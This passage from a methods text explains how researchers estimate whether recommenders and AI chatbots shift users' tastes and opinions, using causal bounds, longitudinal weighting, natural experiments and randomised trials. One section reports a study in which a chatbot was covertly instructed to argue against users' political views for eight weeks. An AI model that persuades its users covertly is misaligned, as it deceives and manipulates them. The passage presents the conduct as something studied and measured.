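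The range is wide because the same percentages can come from very different populations. The table shows the two extremes for 1,000 people.

| How people would choose | Fewest changed by the AI | Most changed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI after either conversation | 455 | 156 |
| AI only after talking to an AI | 246 | 545 |
| AI only after talking to a human | 0 | 299 |
| A human after either conversation | 299 | 0 |

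In both columns, 701 people choose AI after an AI conversation and 455 after a human one. The AI conversation was necessary for the choice of 246 of the 701 (35%) in one column and 545 (78%) in the other. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 27% to 86%.

If nobody is pushed the other way, the third row of the table is zero and the probability is exactly 35%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is doubtful here because a disappointing conversation with a human could make someone choose AI next time.

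Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. Here the risk ratio is only 1.54, so the experiment can't establish whether the conversation was more likely than not to have been necessary.

The smaller the average effect, the less these limits reveal about one person. Suppose a system shifts everyone's average taste by 0.034 SD, as in the eight-week trial used earlier for the sample size calculation. The share of people above the old midpoint would rise from 50% to about 51.4%. For someone above that midpoint, the probability that they would not be there without the system would lie between 3% and 97%. A very large experiment could measure the average shift precisely and still not narrow this range.

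Information about the person helps more. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows how to narrow the limits with other measured characteristics. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the people in the emotional-support experiments came from two equally large groups:

| Group | Chose AI after an AI | Chose AI after a human | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
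| Already keen on AI | 95% | 80% | 16–21% |
| Not keen on AI | 45.2% | 11% | 76–100% |
| Everyone, ignoring group | 70.1% | 45.5% | 35–78% |
| Everyone, using group | 70.1% | 45.5% | 35–47% |

Knowing a person's group would then change the answer completely. The groups must be based on characteristics measured before the conversation, since the conversation could change anything measured afterwards. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach by using partial knowledge of which factors influence which others.

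The limits also change when people choose their own exposure. Suppose that 40 of 100 people use an AI assistant, and 32 of them prefer AI support to human support. Of the 60 non-users, 18 prefer AI support. If we treated this as a randomised comparison, the probability of necessity for the 32 users would be between 63% and 88%. But suppose a randomised trial shows that 42 of the 100 would prefer AI support if nobody used an assistant. Those 42 include the 18 non-users, so the other 24 must be users. At least 8 and at most 16 of the 32 users therefore prefer AI support because of the assistant, which gives a true range of 25% to 50%. The first range was too high because many users would have preferred AI support anyway.

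A platform can also experiment on one person by randomising topics instead of people, much as the MovieLens experiment randomised films. It might promote ten topics to a user for several months, hold back ten similar ones, and then measure the user's taste for all twenty. The average difference between the two sets estimates the effect of promotion on that person. If each measurement has a random error of 1 SD, the standard error of that difference is 0.45 SD, so only a difference of about 0.9 SD or more could be distinguished from chance. Interest in a promoted topic can also spread to one that the platform held back, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

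## Tracing drift from usage logs and natural experiments

Most questions about drift come up after the fact, when nobody has run a randomised experiment. The only evidence of how a feed or an assistant affected its users is then a log of what the system showed and what people did next. Logs are large and easy to collect, but they are biased because a recommender shows people what they already lean towards. Exposure therefore predicts later taste even if it has no effect on it.

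*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes someone who visits Amazon to look at winter gloves, notices a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. By counting such clicks, analysts have estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But a person buying gloves in winter might have searched for a hat anyway, so click counts can overstate the recommender's effect. This problem is worse when measuring changes in taste, because the interest that led to the recommendation will keep shaping the person's choices for months.

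### Habit or fixed preference

Economists faced this problem when they studied why shoppers keep buying the same brand. Buying it once may make people more likely to buy it again, or they may have preferred it all along. Since James Heckman's 1981 work, economists have called the first case structural, or true, state dependence and the second spurious state dependence.

Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A on 80% of their trips, the other half buy it on 20%, and no purchase affects the next. Among people who have just bought A, 68% will buy it next time, compared with 32% of those who have just bought something else. The same percentages would appear if all shoppers were identical and buying A raised each shopper's chance of buying it next time from 32% to 68%. An analyst with data on only two trips per person can't distinguish these populations.

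A third trip helps tell the two populations apart. After two purchases of A in a row, 76% of the first population buy it again, but still only 68% of the second. This test assumes that each person's underlying taste is fixed. In real life, tastes also change for reasons unrelated to past purchases, so a long log may fit either explanation. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) prove in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* that without further assumptions, choice data alone can never rule out a state dependence of zero. After adding restrictions from economic theory and outside variables that shift choices, they conclude that habit accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of purchases across the grocery categories they study.

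Even true state dependence does not necessarily mean that tastes have changed. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that repeat buying remained after they allowed flexibly for differences between people, and that temporary runs in taste did not explain it. They then considered whether past purchases change preferences, or whether people stick with a brand because searching takes effort or because they have learned what the brand is like.

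Drift is even harder to trace when logs begin long after a user joined. If a user joined a platform in 2019 and the log starts in 2024, the first recorded choice already reflects five years of exposure, and an analyst who treats it as a fresh start will confuse old habits with fixed taste. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) studied this error in shopping records in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* and report that it can bias the estimated strength of state dependence by a factor as large as 2 to 2.5.

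### When taste and exposure drive each other

A recommender adds a complication that a supermarket shelf mostly lacks, because it responds to the taste it may have changed. Suppose a platform shows some political content to a random half of 2,000 new users. A month later, 50% of those who saw it like such content, compared with 30% of the rest. The recommender now takes over. It shows more of the content to 80% of the users who like it and to 20% of those who don't. At the end of the second month, the probability that a user likes the content is

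$$0.2 + 0.5\,L + 0.1\,A_2$$

where $L$ is 1 if the user liked it after the first month, and $A_2$ is 1 if the user saw it in the second.

| Early exposure | Liked it after a month | Users | Saw it in the second month | Final liking if they saw it | Final liking if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 400 | 80% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 500 | 100 | 30% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 300 | 240 | 80% | 70% |
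| No | No | 700 | 140 | 30% | 20% |

The effect we want is the difference in final liking between showing the content to everyone in both months and showing it to nobody. Early exposure raises $L$ by 0.20, half of which carries over, and later exposure adds 0.10, so the true effect is 0.20.

Comparing the 500 users who saw the content in both months with the 620 who never saw it overstates the effect of exposure. At the end, 70% of the first group and 25% of the second like the content, a gap of 45 percentage points. More than half of that gap exists because the recommender selected people who already liked the content. If neither exposure had any effect, and 40% of users liked the content after the first month whether or not they had seen it, the gap would still be 29 points.

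An analyst who knows about this problem will probably compare only users with the same liking after a month, $L$. Among users who liked the content at that point, 80% of those who saw it both times like it at the end, compared with 70% of those who never saw it. The gap is also 10 percentage points among users who didn't like it after a month. This estimate is half the true effect, because the early exposure worked by changing $L$, and holding $L$ fixed removes the early exposure's contribution.

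Holding $L$ fixed can also create a new bias, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose some users follow politics in the news, which makes them more likely to enjoy the content in both months, and the log doesn't record this. Among users who liked the content, those without early exposure will more often be news followers than those with it. Comparing these two groups makes early exposure look less effective than it was, because the unexposed users were more interested in politics to begin with.

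Medical researchers face the same difficulty when doctors adjust treatments over time. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* uses the HIV drug zidovudine as an example. A patient's CD4 immune cell count predicted both whether they would receive the drug and whether they would survive, and earlier doses had already changed the count. Similarly, in a recommender's log, what a user liked earlier predicts both what the system will recommend and what the user will like later, and past recommendations have already influenced those earlier likes.

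### Recovering the effect

The g-formula solves the problem by averaging over earlier liking instead of holding it fixed. For a chosen sequence of exposures, $a_1$ then $a_2$, it gives

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid A_1=a_1, L=l, A_2=a_2]\; P(L=l \mid A_1=a_1)$$

where $Y$ is final liking. The last term is the important one. It uses the mix of likers and non-likers that the early exposure produces, before the recommender has selected anyone.

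With both exposures, half of the users like the content after a month, so the result is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. With neither, it is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. The difference is 0.20, as it should be.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by a different route. It counts each user more heavily the less likely they were to get the exposure they got. Of the 500 users who saw the content early and liked it, 400 saw it again, so each of them counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ people. Of the 500 who saw it early and didn't like it, only 100 saw it again, and each counts as $1/0.2 = 5$. Both groups now stand for 500 people, and the weighted average of their final liking is 0.55. The same calculation for users who never saw the content gives 0.35. In general, as *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* sets out, the weight covers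 every exposure in the sequence. Leaving aside traits measured before the first exposure, the formula is

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = E\left[\frac{I(A_1=a_1, A_2=a_2)}{P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1, L)}\;Y\right]$$

where $I$ is 1 for users who followed the chosen sequence and 0 for everyone else. In the example, early exposure was equally likely for all, so its probability doesn't change the average.

Both methods assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the analyst has accounted for everything that influenced both exposure and later taste. Suppose an outside researcher has to guess from clicks which users liked the content after a month, and guesses right for 80% of them. If the recommender has better data that identify exactly who liked it, applying the g-formula to the researcher's guesses gives an effect of 0.40, which is double the true effect and hardly better than the naive estimate of 0.45.

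However, if the recommender relies on the same clicks as the researcher, the g-formula gives exactly 0.20, even though one guess in five is wrong. The researcher doesn't need to know users' true tastes, only the information the recommender used to choose content. This gives a company a large advantage over outsiders, since it can record every input to its own system, but it still can't record why people open the app. Someone who has become interested in politics through a new job may open it more often and therefore see more political content.

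The other assumption is overlap, which requires that every kind of user had some chance of each exposure. A recommender that always shows the top-scoring item violates this assumption. If the system in the example had shown the content to all likers and to nobody else, no user who disliked it after early exposure would have seen it again. The share of these users who would like it after a second exposure could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The log would also have no data on likers who weren't shown the content. Without further assumptions, the effect could be anywhere between −0.04 and 0.76.

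If a company can perfectly explain every exposure, it therefore has no comparable users who differ in what they saw. It can fix this by having the recommender choose partly at random and store the probability of each choice, but the random part can't be tiny. If only 1% of the 500 non-likers saw the content again, five people would represent all 500, and chance variation in those five alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.10.

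Drift involves hundreds of exposures, which makes overlap much harder to achieve. If a user has an even chance of seeing political content on each of 30 days, only about one user in a billion will see it every day, so analysts cannot compare such users with others directly. Instead, they have to summarise exposure, for example as the share of politics in a month's feed, and assume a simple relation between that share and later taste. Models of this kind, fitted with the weights described above, are called marginal structural models.

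A model can predict changes in taste without identifying their cause. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a recommender around a causal diagram in which unobserved events, such as a pregnancy, shift people's preferences from one period to the next. They acknowledged that past interactions can also influence later preferences, but left this influence out for simplicity and because they expected its effect to be weaker. The model performed well at predicting what people would choose after their tastes had shifted, but it can't be used to test whether the recommender caused the shift, because it assumes that past interactions have no effect on later preferences.

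### Other words as the comparison

Researchers can avoid modelling how a system chose what to show users by finding an event that changed what users saw. They then use something the event did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 created a natural experiment. Early versions overused certain words, especially "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined whether people began to use these words in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. They transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts after training a classifier to remove scripted episodes.

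Nobody can observe how often podcasters would have said "delve" in a world without ChatGPT. The study estimates it with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same course before the launch:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\, y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $y_{jt}$ is the share of episodes in month $t$ that contain donor word $j$. Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 1,000 episodes before the launch, and two donor words appeared in 8 and 16. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a weighted average of 10, matching the word. If the donors later rise to 9 and 17, the synthetic control rises to 11. If the word has risen to 16, the estimated effect is 5 episodes per thousand, or 45% above the synthetic control.

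In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues ran the same procedure on each of 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None diverged from its synthetic control as much as "delve" did, relative to how well the control had fitted before the launch. "Delve" rose by 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier launch dates.

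The donors are the weak point because ChatGPT might influence how people use all words. If it had raised the donors in the example from 10 to 11, the true effect would be 6 per thousand, not 5. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded each word's closest synonyms, which speakers might drop in favour of that word, and used only donors that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided. They accept that some interference may remain. Another event in late 2022 that promoted the same odd set of words would also invalidate the design, but it is hard to think of one.

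By 2026 the use of "delve" had fallen back, and in the sample covering all topics it was 35% below its synthetic control in the last six months of data. The decline began around when newer models used the word less and the public came to see it as a mark of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. Comparing only 2022 with 2026 would have shown lower use and missed the earlier rise. The use of other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated.

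The podcast data don't record who used ChatGPT, so they can't show that talking to it changes a person's speech. To test this, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. A few minutes is too short to show drift, and word choice is minor compared with values. Together, though, the two studies link an effect on individuals, measured in a randomized experiment, to a lasting shift in a population.

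### Breaks at model releases

Researchers can also compare trends before and after a system is updated. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots learn beliefs from their users, repeat them to the same users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in the next round of training. If so, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and this decline should speed up after each release of a model trained on newer human data.

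They tested this on WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 people over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each message, and a program arranged them in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Diversity was high if two randomly picked concepts were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

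The method, a regression kink design, looks for a change of slope at the date $t_0$ when the model was switched:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

The old slope, $b$, represents the trend that would have continued without the new model, and $c$ is the model's estimated effect on that trend. This assumes that other influences on users, such as the seasons or growing familiarity with chatbots, change smoothly and shouldn't produce a kink on that day.

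On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. Other measures agreed less well, and at one switch one of them pointed upwards, though not significantly. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for who they were and for the passage of time. All six versions of that analysis showed a loss of diversity after updates, but the loss was statistically significant in only two. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

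A curved trend can also produce an apparent kink where nothing happened. Suppose diversity falls by $0.001\,t^2$ over 12 months. Straight lines fitted to the two halves of the year have slopes of −0.006 and −0.018 a month, so the rate of decline seems to triple at the midpoint. Checking for kinks at dates with no release, as Yakura and colleagues did, helps to expose this error.

Even a genuine kink has several possible explanations. A new version differs from the old one in abilities and style as well as training data, so people may start using it for different tasks. People who get a good answer on the first try also have less reason to rephrase the question. Both would change the concepts in the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. The design is better suited to testing whether an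 update changed how people use a chatbot than to testing for the feedback loop that inspired it.

### Hurricanes and house moves

To learn whether past choices shape taste, researchers can look for events that force people into unusual choices for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Levine and Seiler (2022) used hurricanes for this purpose in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*. Before a storm, people buy so much bottled water that shops apparently run out of popular brands, and many households have to buy another. If buying a brand creates a taste for it, some of these households should keep buying the new brand afterwards.

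Across 14 hurricanes and more than 15,000 affected households, brand purchases returned to their earlier pattern as soon as the storm had passed. A standard choice model, which relies on price changes, showed clear state dependence in the same product category. Levine and Seiler trust the hurricane results more, because shops often combine a discount with advertising or a better place on the shelf, and these may still be affecting sales weeks later. They use each household's earlier habits and the behaviour of households far from the storm to estimate what affected households would have bought without it. This approach would fail if hurricanes changed brand choice in some other way, for example by disrupting people's shopping for months, but the researchers looked for such effects and found none that explained the result.

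A move to another state changes what shops offer for decades instead of a week. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2010), 38,000 American households reported where they had lived, and the researchers matched the answers to their purchases in 238 product categories. Brand shares differ a lot between states, so movers carry a history from one market into another. The study places each mover on a scale between two groups of people who never moved:

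$$\beta = \frac{\text{mover's share} - \text{share in birth state}}{\text{share in current state} - \text{share in birth state}}$$

Suppose a brand has 40% of the market where someone grew up and 70% where they live now. The mover would buy it 70% of the time if only current prices, advertising and availability mattered, and 40% of the time if only the past did. On average, about 60% of the gap closes immediately after the move, which takes this person to 58%. The rest closes slowly. This person would reach only 64% after 25 years, and movers still differ detectably from lifelong residents after 50 years.

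This neatly solves the problem described earlier, that choices depend on what is on offer as well as on taste. The immediate jump measures the effect of the new offer, because the person's history is the same the day after the move as the day before, and the slow change that follows measures the effect of history. That slow change need not reflect taste in the strict sense. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "preference" to mean willingness to pay, and say that learning about quality or long exposure to advertising could produce the same pattern.

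The design would fail if people who move already had unusual tastes, between those of their old and new neighbours. A small group of households moved during the study, and their purchases before the move were close to those of other people in their birth state. For brands that reached the shops only after a person had moved, where that person used to live made no detectable difference. Both results suggest that the effect comes from people's history rather than from the kind of person who moves.

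The findings on hurricanes and on moves are compatible, though they look contradictory. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, past purchases have a weight of 0.38 in current choices, and their influence fades by 2.6% a year. Households in the hurricane study bought water in about 43% of weeks. After 20 years of buying at that rate, a household that bought a different brand once would change its next choice by about 0.1 percentage points, which is probably too little to detect. A test of one exposure can therefore show no effect even when thousands of exposures have a large one.

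People who change platforms offer a similar comparison, since they bring tastes formed on the old platform to a new feed. But they often switch because their tastes have changed, and the new recommender starts to adapt within days, so the immediate jump in their behavior would be harder to separate from the slower change that follows. A platform ban or long outage makes a better natural experiment because users don't choose it.

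### Bots with borrowed histories

Moves and outages are rare, and outside researchers can't order YouTube to change its feed, but they can give several bots the same viewing history and then have them behave differently. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right content. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar.

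The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

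This is good evidence that the recommender wasn't offering these viewers more extreme videos than they went on to choose, but much weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The method treats the gap between a person's viewing and the bots' viewing as a measure of preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped create that preference. For example, a viewer's feed might have had an average partisanship of 0.60 for years, until their own taste reached 0.60 as well. If the platform then lowers its recommendations to 0.50, the bots will watch less partisan videos than the viewer, and the method will count the 0.10 difference as the viewer's own preference. Drift also can't occur in the bots during the experiment, because they have no tastes.

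The comparison uses an account that follows the recommender's suggestions, which is different from a person with no recommender. The real viewers also saw recommendations while building the histories that the bots copied. The comparison also depends on YouTube treating the bots as it would treat people, even though the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

A second experiment measured how quickly old viewing history stops affecting recommendations. Bots watched the videos in a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. After about 30 videos from the moderate history, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they declined more slowly if the far-right history had been longer. If someone's logs show a sidebar still full of far-right videos long after they tried to change, the cause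 is probably what they keep watching, since the old history alone should have lost its influence by then.

### Crediting single items

People who find that a feed has changed them may want to know which videos did it. Companies could also show an item less often if they knew it changed people's tastes. Cai, Feng and colleagues, in *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, estimate how much receiving one item, $v$, changes the probability that users like another item, $j$.

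The method works from existing logs. It divides the records into short periods, because both the recommendation of $v$ and the appeal of $j$ vary over time. Within each period, it compares users who had already received $v$ with users who hadn't, and leaves out the few who first received it midway through. It then pairs each user with a similar one from the other group and averages the differences in liking for $j$. The matched user stands in for the same user under the other condition, so the estimate is wrong if the pairs differ in some way that the chosen features don't capture. One such difference is nearly unavoidable, since people who have received $v$ have often received many other recommendations too.

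The number of pairs is another difficulty. A catalogue of 7,000 titles contains 49 million ordered pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 2.4 million false positives if no item had any effect. Cai and colleagues devote much of their paper to making the calculation fast enough, but this doesn't reduce the number of false positives.

Even correct estimates for single items don't add up to the effect of the whole feed. In the two-month example, suppose the platform shows the early content and then lets the recommender respond as usual. Final liking is 50.0%, compared with 38.8% without the early content, so the effect of the early exposure is 0.112. Of this, 0.10 comes directly from the change in liking, and 0.012 comes from the recommender showing more of the content to users who like it. The later exposure has an effect of 0.10. Adding the two effects gives 0.212 instead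 of the true total of 0.20, because the 0.012 from later exposure is counted twice.

Dividing credit is also hard when every exposure is identical. In the mere exposure example from the first section, 300 items at 0.90 raise a user's taste by 0.271, from 0.30 to 0.571. Removing any one item would lower the final taste by 0.00066. Multiplying that by 300 gives 0.198, so more than a quarter of the drift is not credited to any item. An analyst could instead credit each item with the change that followed it. These credits add up to 0.271, but the first item gets almost twice as much as the last, even though swapping them would make no difference.

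The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each item's contribution over every possible order. It would give each of the 300 items 0.0009. This figure follows a convention for sharing credit fairly and doesn't predict what would happen if the company removed an item.

The choice of convention matters more when exposures reinforce each other. Suppose a video that explains an argument and a video that applies it each raise a user's taste by 0.02 alone, but raise it by 0.10 together. Removing either one reduces the increase by 0.08, so each seems responsible for most of the change. Under biased assimilation, an early video that turns a mild dislike into a mild liking reverses the effect of every later video of the same kind, so all of those later effects could be attributed to it.

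A company deciding whether to withdraw one item needs only the effect of that change, with the recommender allowed to respond, which is 0.112 in the two-month example. Someone who wants to know how much the whole feed has changed their preferences needs the effect of replacing the entire sequence, which can't be worked out from a list of items ranked by their separate effects.

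## What long-run studies of feeds and AI assistants have found

Researchers can measure the effect of repeated exposure to a feed or AI assistant by randomly assigning people to use it for weeks. Several teams have done this, though "long-run" usually means a month or two. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a three-week trial and notes that earlier chatbot trials of this kind ran for three to five weeks.

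Most of these trials measured attitudes (such as opinions about a policy or product) or habits (such as how people phrase questions). People's attitudes can change because they have learned something, so a shift in attitude doesn't necessarily mean their tastes have changed.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant could slowly change people's opinions without telling them. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

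- For 1,422 people, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot throughout.
- The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert instructions told the chatbot to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences.

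By the end, opinions in the covert group had moved 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069) towards the chatbot's side, compared with the other two groups before the open conversation. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

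The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics to talk about, which raised the share to 60% by the end. On average, the chatbot mentioned basic income to each person in only two or three conversations over the eight weeks.

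The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't explain the whole difference. People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear at least one argument against their view. Dividing the covert group's effect by that increase gives 0.068 SD for the people reached, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

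The trial is good evidence that occasional hints from an assistant have little effect on opinions about a policy. It is much weaker evidence about feeds, which can show someone dozens of items on one subject in a day.

### Whether the influence built up

Velez and colleagues also asked all participants one question about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The differences between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with standard errors of 0.017 to 0.020. None was distinguishable from zero, and there was no clear upward trend.

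These surveys were too imprecise to rule out a slow build-up. If opinion had shifted steadily to a final difference of 0.034 SD, the difference halfway through would have been 0.017 SD, about one standard error. Even the full 0.034 SD would have been statistically significant only about half the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the weekly differences would have helped little, because some were positive and others negative.

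Other results suggest that the influence faded between conversations. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers warn against reading these figures as causal, because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in each group. Still, the pattern looks more like repeated temporary shifts than drift.

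Fading is clearer in a pilot on the same platform. Before the main trial, the researchers paid 4,423 users to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot stressed the mental health benefits of social media to a randomly chosen group and gave the rest a balanced account. The table shows how far the first group's attitudes differed from the second's.

| Time of survey | Difference in attitudes |
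|---|---|
| During the pilot | 0.17 SD |
| 3 weeks later | 0.10 SD |
| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| About 9 weeks later | 0.03 SD |

The effect roughly halved every four weeks. An influence that fades at this rate levels off even if the exposure continues. If each week of exposure adds the same amount, the total approaches a limit of about 6.3 times the effect of a single week, and reaches three quarters of that limit after eight weeks. Adaptation in the exposure models described earlier also makes the influence level off.

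The effect on one answer lasted longer than most. Eight weeks later, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower among people who had heard the favourable account. This is a belief about facts, so the change is closer to learning than to a shift in taste.

The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the main trial but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows whether the 0.034 SD shift lasted.

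### How earlier answers sharpened the estimate

The trial could detect such a small effect only because the researchers knew a lot about people's opinions beforehand. The final comparison involved 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 others. If the outcome has an SD of 1, a plain difference between groups of this size has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1154} + \tfrac{1}{1412}} = 0.040$$

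which is larger than the effect itself. The pilot, which made no adjustment and had similar numbers of people, had standard errors of 0.038 to 0.043.

The reported standard error for the main trial is 0.018. The analysis used six measures of each person's opinion on basic income from before the covert arguments began, along with which side they had started on and how they had used the platform. Using this information reduced the standard error from 0.040, a reduction that would otherwise have required almost five times as many participants. A reduction of that size implies that the earlier information accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the final answers.

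Even so, the trial was small for the effect it found. This much adjustment lowers the sample needed from the earlier figure of 13,600 people per group to about 2,800, still roughly twice what the trial had. The researchers' preregistered one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.025, which would have been about 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the usual cutoff for significance.

Asking the same question several times before exposure starts is an easy way to gain precision, because averaging the answers reduces noise. This works best for opinions that are stable from month to month and would help less with a measure such as mood.

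The change in the chatbot's behaviour was far easier to detect than the change in people's opinions. The chatbot argued against the person's view at least once for 44% of the covert group and for fewer than 1% of the others, so a few dozen users' logs would have been enough to detect the difference. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, the covert group also rated theirs 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it.

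### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues found a much larger change in a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, the 981 people in the analysis said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

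| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Change for AI | Change for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |

Preference for AI rose by 12.8 points more in the group that discussed personal topics with ChatGPT than in the group that discussed non-personal topics. Since every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show how preferences would have changed over a month without it.

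Preference for AI was also 11.4 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group before the conversations began. If the groups were of similar size, that gap is more than three standard errors, which random assignment would rarely produce. Dropout may be the cause, because the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been quicker to leave the group that required it.

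The analysis adjusts for each person's initial preference and still finds a clear difference between the groups. The unequal start is also unlikely to have caused the rise by itself, since a group that scores unusually high by chance tends to score lower at the next measurement. The adjustment doesn't correct for dropout, though. If people left the personal group because they were coming to dislike the conversations, the average change among those who remained would look more favourable to AI than the change across the whole group.

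The 28-day trial is better evidence that using AI increases people's preference for it than the short experiments discussed earlier. In those experiments, 70.1% of participants chose AI after talking to an AI, compared with 45.5% after talking to a human. Before the conversations, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI, so the share choosing AI rose by about 2 points after an AI conversation and fell by about 17 after a human one. This suggests that most of the difference came from the people who talked to a human, though the comparison is rough because the question changed slightly between the two choices, from "another participant" to "a human stranger".

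The short experiments also show that people learned about the AI. After five minutes with it, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had wanted to talk to a human now rated the AI's support about as highly as people who had chosen AI had rated it beforehand. They may value emotional support as much as they did before, but have learned that an AI can provide more of it than they thought.

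The 28-day trial didn't measure these beliefs in the same way, so its results can't separate learning from a change in taste. It also measured what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they do. In the ChatGPT withdrawal trial, for example, reported AI use differed from recorded use.

### Why the two trials differ

The covert arguments changed support for basic income by about 1 point in eight weeks, while personal conversations changed the preference for AI by 12.8 points in four weeks. An obvious reason is the amount of exposure. The typical person in the covert group saw a few sentences on basic income, whereas those in the ChatGPT trial talked for at least two hours with the AI they were later asked to judge.

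People also had more reason to change their minds about ChatGPT than about basic income. A month of helpful conversations with ChatGPT is direct evidence of what talking to it is like, whereas a sentence in favour of basic income is someone else's opinion, and the person reading it may already know the arguments against it.

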